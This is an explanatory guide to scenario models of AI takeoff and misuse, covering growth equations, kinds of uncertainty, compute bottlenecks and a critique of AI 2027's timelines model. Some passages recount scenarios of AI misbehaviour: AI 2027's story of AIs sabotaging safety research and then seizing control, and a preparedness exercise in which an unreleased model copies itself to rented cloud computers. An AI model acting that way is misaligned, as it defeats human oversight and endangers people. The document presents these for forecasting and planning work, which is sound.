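# How to build and test scenario models of AI takeoff and misuse under uncertainty

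## What is a scenario model of AI, and what can it be asked to do?

A scenario model of artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of explicit assumptions from which an analyst works out how events could unfold. Most of these models are about either AI systems that improve very quickly, largely by doing AI research themselves, or people who use AI to cause serious harm. The assumptions can be equations, a network of probabilities, a branching story or the rules of a game. Academics, think tanks and AI companies build these models, and regulators have started to expect something similar from developers.

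AI takeoff and catastrophic misuse are difficult to model because no AI system has gone from human-level research ability to something far beyond it, and no attacker has caused mass casualties with the help of AI. Decisions still rest on models of both. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models identify risks partly through scenario analysis and set out their forecasting methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, point out that such rules leave the method largely undefined. The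 European code calls for "state of the art" modelling, but there is no consensus on what that is. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, find that there are no resolved forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by which to judge forecasters' records.

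### Takeoff and misuse

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

Sarma and colleagues compare two measures of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades to centuries, moderate if it lasts months to years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that slow takeoff would be extremely rapid by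 historical standards. The two measures can give different results. If a company's systems became superintelligent within six months and the company kept them in-house, the takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's measure but would not appear in output statistics.

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of AI, as when a criminal gang uses a language model to write ransomware. This excludes accidents and cases in which an AI system pursues harmful ends of its own. Analysts express the AI's contribution as uplift, which is how much it raises a person's speed or chance of success at a task compared with working without AI. At least for cybercrime, misuse modellers can draw on a long record of people doing the same things without AI, an advantage that takeoff modellers lack.

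### Forecasts, scenarios, models and threat models

Suppose someone warns that criminals will soon use AI to shut down a hospital network. The warning could be any of four things, and arguments about AI often go wrong because each side has a different one in mind.

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an outcome, such as a 10 per cent chance that it happens by the end of next year. A scenario describes a course of events that could happen, with or without a probability. For example, a gang buys stolen passwords, uses an AI agent to map a hospital's network, and encrypts the patient records on a holiday weekend. Either may come from a model, which is a set of assumptions. In this example, the assumptions would cover how many gangs exist, how often each one attempts an attack, what share of attempts succeed, and how AI changes these figures.

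A threat model sets out who could do what harm, and how. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) treats threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that deals with harm intended by an adversary. For the hospital, a threat model might identify moderately skilled gangs that can get into the network but can't write the malware, which an AI system would do for them. It need not contain a date, a probability or a plot. AI companies already use threat models. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for a threat-modelling exercise in advance whenever the company expects a new model to go significantly beyond the current frontier.

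The terms overlap in practice. Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. They take their definition of risk from the engineers Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, who divide it into three parts: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A scenario describes what can happen and some of the consequences, but it doesn't include a likelihood unless someone adds a number.

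### Four forms

Takeoff models often consist of equations. The simplest common form, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as his starting point, is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

where *A* is some measure of AI capability, *k* is a constant, and *r* fixes how strongly present capability feeds back into the pace of progress. Doubling *A* multiplies that pace by 2 to the power *r*. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is lower, growth is slower than exponential, and if it is higher, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this last outcome literally. The defence of the equation is that it may fit well over a limited stretch, as an exponential fits the early growth of a population that later runs out of food.

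Probability networks are more common for modeling misuse. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each network combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes.

The best-known written narrative is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company through an intelligence explosion to one of two endings. The year in the title can lead people to read it as a forecast. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Lifland explains that the team considered 2027 about the most likely single year, but gave particular plot details, such as the goals the AIs acquire, perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance.

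In games, people play the decision-makers, and their choices partly determine what happens. RAND's 2024 "Day After" exercises put participants into the aftermath of AGI. The participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much warning they believed they had.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

An engineer estimating the cost of a familiar type of road bridge knows the bill will consist of steel, concrete, labour, piling and traffic diversions. She does not know what steel will cost in two years or how deep the firm ground lies. This is parameter uncertainty, which means she has the right model but lacks some of the numbers. Earlier bridges give her a range for each.

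Structural uncertainty is not knowing whether a model has the right equations, causes and actors in it. Someone estimating the price of a machine that nobody has built faces a similar problem, because she can't be sure her list of parts is right. A part that no one has thought of may turn out to be the most expensive, and pricing the listed parts more carefully won't reveal it.

The uncertainty is worse still if the designers, the insurers and the people who would live next to the machine cannot agree on which list to use, how likely the machine is to work, or whether a working one would be good. Analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Averaging their estimates would produce a figure that none of them believes.

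AI takeoff has all three. For parameter uncertainty, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper on the timing of an intelligence explosion, cites an estimate of a returns parameter, similar in role to Ord's *r*, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.727 to 2.094. The critical value lies inside that range, so the same equation and evidence leave open whether the process runs away. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the wait before the explosion is 1/(*εg*), where *g* is the present rate of growth and *ε* is the amount by which the growth exponent exceeds its critical value, so halving *ε* doubles the wait. If values of *ε* very close to zero are plausible, the mean wait is infinite, even counting only the cases in which the explosion is certain to happen. An analyst could then report a median date but not a mean.

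The choice of equation introduces structural uncertainty. Ord shows that if progress is proportional to *A* log *A*, capability eventually grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. No value of *r* in the standard equation produces such a curve. A sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller changes the inputs to see how much the output changes, would therefore miss this possibility if it varied only *k* and *r*. A narrow range of results from such an analysis is weak evidence that the conclusion is robust.

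As evidence of deep uncertainty, Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timelines and risk. Even if a government official and a venture capitalist accepted the same forecast, they could act differently because they weigh security against innovation differently. For misuse models, Jackson and colleagues find that experts disagree about the structure of catastrophic scenarios as well as the key numbers in them.

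### Five uses, and how to test for each

Given so much uncertainty, it may seem odd to build these models at all. Whether it is depends on what they are for.

Prediction is the most obvious use of a scenario model, and its test is the most familiar. Over many questions, events that the forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance should happen about seven times in ten. The predictions have to be precise enough to be proved wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that a prediction phrased with a word like "significantly" is much harder to falsify, and so much less useful for improving the model. Forecasts of takeoff itself can't be scored yet, only forecasts of intermediate steps. A forecast can also pass the test without being much help, because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, a decision-maker who learns that an event has a 20 per cent chance still knows little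 about whether any particular action would change that chance.

A model can also expose assumptions. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, for example, derives the speed of takeoff from how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training becomes more efficient. RAND considers its main contribution to be making explicit what anyone must assume to predict takeoff, and showing that the answer depends largely on the speed of automation, which is disputed. Murray and colleagues likewise publish the exact numbers from their cyber models so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree, though they advise against using those numbers for decisions at present. There is some sign that this works. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, varied much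 more than their figures for the chance of success (in part, no doubt, because a probability cannot exceed 1). A critic who rejects a model's result should be able to find the assumption responsible, change it and see what follows. Jackson and colleagues go further and argue that building a risk model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because the work reveals gaps in the evidence.

Scenarios can be used to find weak points in a plan, and this may not require probabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) asks the reader to imagine that an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Who would detect this today? Which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers would it need to stop the model? An official can answer these questions, or discover that they have no answer, without estimating how likely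 the event is. Scenarios used this way should reveal gaps that others can confirm now, and the set should be varied enough to reveal different kinds of gaps. An American set of 15 national planning scenarios lacked this variety. Twelve of them concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed towards it.

Touzet and colleagues would object that scenarios without estimates of likelihood cannot support real trade-offs, and they have a point, because a government that finds forty gaps and has money to close five must rank them somehow. Mengesha and colleagues rank them by how many scenarios each capability helps in, or by how badly the worst scenarios go without it. This avoids explicit probabilities, though counting every scenario equally is also a weighting. Their pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the research team itself supplied the ratings. The record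 of planning around a likely event supports their approach. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the pandemic that came was COVID-19. The register was not far wrong as a forecast, but it failed as a guide to preparation because the preparations had not allowed for a disease that people without symptoms could pass on.

The reverse can happen when people use a scenario to rehearse decisions, because the exercise can succeed even if the scenario proves false. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) describes tabletop exercises as a form of experiential learning. Small groups work through an unfolding crisis under time pressure and practise responses to situations that are hard to reproduce in a classroom. Suppose a hospital's managers rehearse the AI-assisted attack described above, find that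 nobody on duty at a weekend has the authority to disconnect the network, and fix this. The attack never comes, but two years later an ordinary software failure calls for the same decision, and the duty manager makes it in minutes.

Such an exercise should be judged by whether people decide better after it than they would have otherwise, not by its accuracy. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes a test of this kind for a framework that helps analysts recognise coordinated manipulation online. Participants would receive a simulated operation in stages, and at each stage decide what they are seeing, how confident they are, what to do, and what evidence would change their minds. The evaluators would then compare people who use the framework with people who use two other methods. The trial has been designed but has no results yet.

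Lastly, a model can be used to persuade. Lifland says openly that this was one purpose of *AI 2027*. He and his coauthors wanted to give others something concrete to dispute and to help people who agreed with them set priorities, but they also thought a story would reach a wide audience and feel more real to those readers than an abstract argument. A better test of success than readership is whether readers come away believing roughly what the evidence supports, with roughly the confidence it supports, because a misleading story can be popular too. Lifland told AXRP that they wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were.

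## How much does a takeoff model's answer depend on its equations?

Most takeoff models borrow their central equation from economists who study how knowledge grows. In the version that Charles Jones published in 1995, a technology improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where *A* is the level of the technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each of them is. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them chase the same ideas. The exponent *β* allows for ideas getting harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, every doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth that a fixed team can achieve by about 30 per cent. A fixed number of human researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones's explanation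 for the steady growth of the past was that the population kept rising too.

AI changes this because software could become the researcher. Suppose an AI system does research as well as a person, and let *A* now stand for its computational efficiency, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The research workforce is then *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the amount of computing power, or compute. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

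$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If compute stays fixed, *δC*^*λ* is a constant, *k*, and this is the growth equation *dA/dt* = *kA*^*r* with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress speeds itself up if *λ* is larger than *β*, because the extra AI researchers from each improvement then more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.5, *r* is 1.1. Ord, who sets out this derivation in an August 2026 paper, points out that the equation describes an explosion of AI labour, since nothing in it makes any single AI more intelligent.

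### What a small change in *r* does

Let *A* be 1 at the start and *k* be 1 a year. For any *r* other than 1, the solution is

$$A(t) = \left[1-(r-1)t\right]^{-1/(r-1)}$$

and for *r* = 1 it is the ordinary exponential.

| Years | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 20.1 | 35.4 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 28.9 | 54.6 | 165 | 3,125 |
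| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 | infinite |

After one year, the four results are so close that a rough measure of AI ability could hardly distinguish them. After five years, they range from 58 to infinity. When *r* is above 1, *A* becomes infinite after 1/(*r* − 1) years, which is ten years for *r* = 1.1.

Progress can be fast even without an explosion, so *k* matters as well as *r*. With *r* at 0.9, *A* never explodes, but it still reaches 1,024 after ten years, or after five if *k* is 2 instead of 1. Ord makes a similar point about a uniform speed-up. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would contain a decade's progress at the old rate.

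### Where the estimates fall

Economists find it hard to measure *λ* and *β* separately, so they estimate the ratio *λ*/*β*, which is above 1 exactly when *r* is. (Several papers also call this ratio *r*.) If a technology has improved by a steady percentage each year while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *λ*/*β* then equals the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort.

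Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares the published estimates. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated 0.83 (interval roughly 0.53 to 1.12) from the history of computer chess. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimated 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) from computer vision. Daniel Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), gave a range of 1 to 4 and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21) for language models. Tadepalli estimated 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52).

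The chess and vision figures fit the worked example. If *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.6, the ratio is 0.83 and *r* is 0.9. If the values are swapped, the ratio is 1.2 and *r* is 1.1. With these values, which are only illustrative, the answer after five years is 58 if AI research is like chess programming and 1,024 if it is like computer vision.

Data from language models don't settle the question, because the growth rates are rough estimates. Tadepalli divides 0.92, his estimate of annual growth in AI efficiency, by 0.86, the growth in research staff at leading AI companies (both continuously compounded), which gives a ratio of 1.07. The 0.92 pools four estimates. The one he considers most relevant is 1.17, which would raise the ratio to 1.36 if used alone. It tracks the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions.

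### Does compute hold research back?

The formula *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β* assumes that more AI researchers can always make more progress with the same chips. But AI researchers also need compute for experiments, and if a million of them have to wait for the same machines, the extra researchers add little.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model compute bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is above 1, more thinking can make up for scarce compute, and the formula for *r* still holds. If *σ* is below 1, the available compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are, and *r* eventually falls to 1 − *β*. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a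 constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves. In the worked example, with *β* at 0.5 and the bottleneck in force from the start, *r* would be 0.5, and *A* would reach about 12 after five years instead of 1,024.

The estimate of *σ* uses 27 observations of wages, compute prices, staff numbers and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as buyers do when one input can replace another. The resulting estimate is 2.58.

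Whitfill and Wu then tried a second specification, in which progress depends on the number of experiments run at close to full scale. The largest models had grown so quickly that each such experiment was getting more expensive, even as each unit of compute got cheaper. Under this assumption, the companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on an input whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests they could not do without it. The estimate of *σ* becomes −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

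Neither result is secure. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, the estimate of 2.58 drops to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but this drop crosses the critical value and ends about one standard error below it. The second estimate depends on the assumption that every company, in every year, used one-third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a figure for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two sources may draw the line between research and training in different places. Still, when figures for a single year differ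 by a factor of 27, it is hard to be confident that the ratio stayed constant for a decade.

A summary of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* responds to the bottleneck argument by pointing out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI could keep speeding them up. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, however, better algorithms also increase the effective size of the frontier model that the experiments have to approach. The dispute therefore depends on whether AI researchers could learn what they need from small experiments. The bottleneck would ease if they became steadily better than people at predicting full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size.

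Training compute might also impose a limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. In their extreme illustration, capability equals training compute *T* multiplied by the smaller of *T* and algorithmic efficiency. If compute stops growing, capability can't exceed *T*², however good the algorithms become.

### Other bottlenecks and other loops

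Tadepalli objects to the standard equation for a different reason. The equation adds up all research labour into one quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

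Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for an explosion to happen. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, just as a factory with one slow machine gains little from speeding up the others. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of compute has to cover more and more tasks, and does less on each. The efficiency condition is the familiar one, with its ratio of 1.07. Tadepalli estimates the corresponding ratio for capability at 3.45, using the growth in the length of task that AI can complete and an assumption about how research work divides between short and long tasks. Each doubling in task length automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. He drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and an explosion followed in 49 per cent of the draws. He says this is not a probability, because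 the ranges reflect the spread of published evidence.

The tasks in Tadepalli's model are poor substitutes for one another, with a baseline elasticity of substitution (*σ*) of 0.61. A value below 1 would nearly rule out an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model, but it doesn't in Tadepalli's because AI keeps taking over the scarce human tasks. AI can't take over the work of chips in the same way. Tadepalli's model doesn't test this compute constraint because it leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training.

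A model can also underestimate growth by leaving out feedback. Davidson's 2023 model combined better software with cheaper hardware, and in 2026 he published a more general one with Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, in which several technologies help to improve each other. Suppose software and chip design each have an *r* of 0.8 on their own. Starting from 1, each reaches 32 after five years. Now suppose each one's rate of progress is also multiplied by the other's level raised to the power 0.3. If both start at 1, they stay equal, so each grows as if its *r* were 1.1. Each then reaches 1,024 after five years and goes on to explode, which neither could do alone. For larger sets of technologies, Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth explodes if the largest eigenvalue of the table of feedback strengths is above 1. This eigenvalue is a single number that measures how strongly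 the whole set reinforces itself. Feedback can also run through the economy, when better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, though these loops are probably slower.

Cunningham and colleagues use existing data to ask whether the software loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They then multiply three quantities, and the loop is strong enough if the product exceeds 1. The first, the return to research, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the capability gained from better algorithms, about 6.5 index points for a 2.7-fold improvement. The third, the percentage increase in research for each extra point, is almost unknown, but it would have to be at least 15 per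 cent for the loop to keep accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9 per cent per index point. Anthropic's engineers reported that its AI made them four times as productive, and the company's later models score about 16 index points higher than its models of early 2025. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that the loop is not self-sustaining at present, though it appears to be getting stronger.

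This conclusion is less robust than it looks. The 9 per cent figure assumes the gain was spread evenly, which could hide a recent increase. If the first eight points had each added only 2 per cent, the last eight would each have had to add nearly 17 per cent, which is above the threshold, to reach the same fourfold total. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is assumed to improve. Cunningham and colleagues' own survey of the evidence includes an estimate of tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold, and changing nothing else, roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be above it.

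### Feedback takes time

All these models treat feedback as continuous. In practice, a company trains an AI system, uses it in research, and only later has a better one. Ord's paper is mainly about how much this difference matters, but it begins with the simpler question of what makes a continuous curve reach infinity at a finite date.

Let the rate of progress be any function *f*(*A*). The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by *f*(*A*), so the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is

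$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this total is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote. For *f*(*A*) = *A*², starting from 1, the total is one year. For *A* log *A*, the total is infinite because later gains don't arrive quite fast enough. Ord suggests that *A* log *A* could arise if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Starting from 2, *A* would still reach about a million after three years and a 45-digit number after five.

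With continuous feedback, only a narrow range of equations, including this one, produce growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Such growth is normal when feedback comes in separate rounds. If the improvement in the *A*² equation arrives once a year, adding *A*² to *A* each time, then *A* grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five years. This is extremely fast, but *A* is still finite after any finite number of years because each step adds a finite amount.

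An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds to fit in before some date, so the rounds have to get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that a vertical asymptote occurs exactly when two conditions hold. The Zeno condition is that the generation times add up to a finite total, as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to 2. The boundlessness condition is that the gains in *A* add up to infinity, which can happen even if each gain is smaller than the one before. If the generation times shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total is infinite, and there is no asymptote even if every round multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. If they shrink slightly faster, so that their total is finite, gains of only 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on are enough.

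The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because someone has to build and test the hardware. After four years speed has risen 64-fold, and from then on it doubles every month. Only a finite number of doublings can happen before any given date, so speed never becomes infinite.

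Ord thinks some minimum generation time is very likely. Developing a new chip-making technology takes decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI shortened the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential once that time reached its minimum, and finally level off. For anyone preparing for takeoff, the length of the minimum matters more than whether one exists. In Solomonoff's example, a minimum of six months per doubling would mean fourfold growth a year, while one month would mean 4,096-fold growth.

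Measurements also cannot establish whether a curve reaches infinity, because that depends on *f*(*A*) at every level up to infinity and measurements cover only a finite range. If ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, a curve that continued this pattern would never have a singularity, though many people would say that one was coming. Ord accepts that increasing returns over some range are evidence for an explosion, but considers the evidence limited unless one already knows the form of the equation. Similarly, passing the 15 per cent threshold would show only that progress was feeding itself at that moment, and Cunningham and colleagues expect some accelerations to be brief. For example, if AI speeds up only one part of the software, and that part already runs at half its maximum efficiency, the boost ends when its efficiency has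 doubled.

### What the curve is a curve of

The shape of the curve also depends on how ability is measured. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, because if *A* grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. The claim that AI progress is "faster than exponential" therefore means little without a stated scale.

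Ord shows that a vertical asymptote is more robust to the choice of scale. If *A* goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm, and the same holds for any two measures that can only grow without limit together. Some calculations don't depend on the scale at all. A different scale for Cunningham and colleagues' capability index wouldn't change whether the loop is self-sustaining, because the change would cancel out when they multiplied.

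Problems arise when one measure can become infinite while another stays finite. For example, the average time a machine runs before making a mistake becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100 per cent, but perfect accuracy on a limited set of tasks is unremarkable. Ord thinks the task-length measure behind Tadepalli's capability estimate behaves somewhat like this. An infinite value would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. Cunningham and colleagues similarly separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs, and in their model the narrow abilities can accelerate on their own.

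### The case for simple equations

Ord argues that even a fragile equation can be useful over a limited stretch, provided that equally simple alternatives fit that stretch worse. A stretch that is short in time may still cover a vast range of ability. In the worked example with *r* = 1.2, *A* passes 3,000 within four years. If some physical limit stopped *A* at a million, the equation would be wrong to predict that *A* becomes infinite, but it would be nearly right until the last few months of the fifth year, and people would have to act before then.

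Simple models also show which measurements would be most useful. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning everything else would remove 24 per cent. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Cunningham and colleagues use their model to list figures that AI companies could publish, such as how they divide research spending between staff and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord would add generation times to the list.

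The defence is weaker on where the useful range ends. Modellers take their numbers from years when people did nearly all the research, which would no longer be true in a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues say they would not expect the steady growth behind their estimate of research returns to continue once AI was improving itself. There is also little evidence about how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, and Davidson and Houlden based their range partly on interviews. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them accepted that the real uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed, and that very dramatic explosions should be given more probability.

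Sarma and colleagues want influential takeoff models to get the adversarial scrutiny that climate and macroeconomic models receive, including challenges to their core assumptions. Tadepalli's results show why that scrutiny has to cover the equations as well as the inputs. If efficiency were the only condition, 56 per cent of his draws would produce an explosion. If capability also had to keep up, 49 per cent would. If research also needed a fixed amount of experimental compute for every unit of thinking, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, none would, because ideas get harder to find in every draw.

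## What happened when AI 2027 was checked by critics and by events?

*AI 2027* has been checked more than any other AI scenario. It came with public code and a set of dated predictions, so critics could rerun the model, and by 2026 anyone could compare the early predictions with what had happened.

The project took more than a year. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author. Thomas Larsen joined them later that year. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

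In the finished story, the leading American company, OpenBrain, has nearly automated its coding by early 2027. China steals the model, which makes the race closer, and within about a year OpenBrain's AIs have improved themselves to superintelligence. Staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee votes to keep racing, and the AIs gradually take control and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it votes to slow down, and the company switches to a safer design that works.

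Lifland told AXRP that writing the second ending also helped the team find out what success would require. The team tried for a while to write a version that did not depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but every attempt needed governments to behave in ways it found unrealistic. Lifland considers that worth knowing, but it is only weak evidence of what governments would do, because it reflects what one team could imagine.

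The numerical supplements are less closely tied to the story than their prominence suggests. The compute forecast came early and went more or less straight into the plot. The supplement on AI goals began as a list of hypotheses, and the team picked one for the story. The timelines and takeoff supplements came late, and Lifland says they mainly explained the team's reasoning, although the takeoff estimates helped to space out the milestones. The 2027 date came from Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the writing began. By publication his median had slipped to 2028, but moving the story would have meant rewriting much of it. So an error in the timelines model doesn't refute the story, but readers can't treat the model as the source of the story's date.

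### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, examines the timelines supplement and its roughly 300 lines of code. The supplement's model estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI as useful as 30 copies of every human coder, each working 30 times as fast.

The simpler of its two methods starts from the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research organisation METR had measured time horizons for a series of AI systems. The model sets the horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025, for an 80 per cent success rate. Each forecaster then chooses the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years and his co-forecaster chose a month and a half. The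 model calculates when the trend in time horizons will reach the chosen length, adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up the research.

Lifland gave 45 per cent of the probability to a horizon that doubles at a steady rate and another 45 per cent to one that accelerates. In the accelerating case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

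$$4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{1-0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

| Doublings | Months elapsed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 5 | 18.4 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 39.5 | 131 working years |
| 30 | 43.1 | 134,000 working years |
| infinitely many | 45 | infinite |

(A working year here is 2,000 hours.) This curve meets Ord's conditions for a vertical asymptote, and the 45 months don't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold. When one Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

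The accelerating curve also makes a large disagreement between the forecasters look small. Lifland's threshold is 80 times his colleague's, but the curve takes less than eight extra months to reach it. If the horizon doubled every 4.5 months without accelerating, it would take an extra 28 months.

Lifland's main argument for such a curve is that a sufficiently capable AI should have an infinite time horizon. If it outperforms the best people on tasks of every length, there may be no length at which its success rate falls below 80 per cent. He also thinks that going from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. titotal finds the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable. He also doubts the claim about skills, since a beginner can get through a week's job by following tutorials but a year's job takes experience. He accepts that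 a curve with an asymptote can be a fair approximation over a short period, but he sees nothing in the data or the arguments that justifies choosing this particular one.

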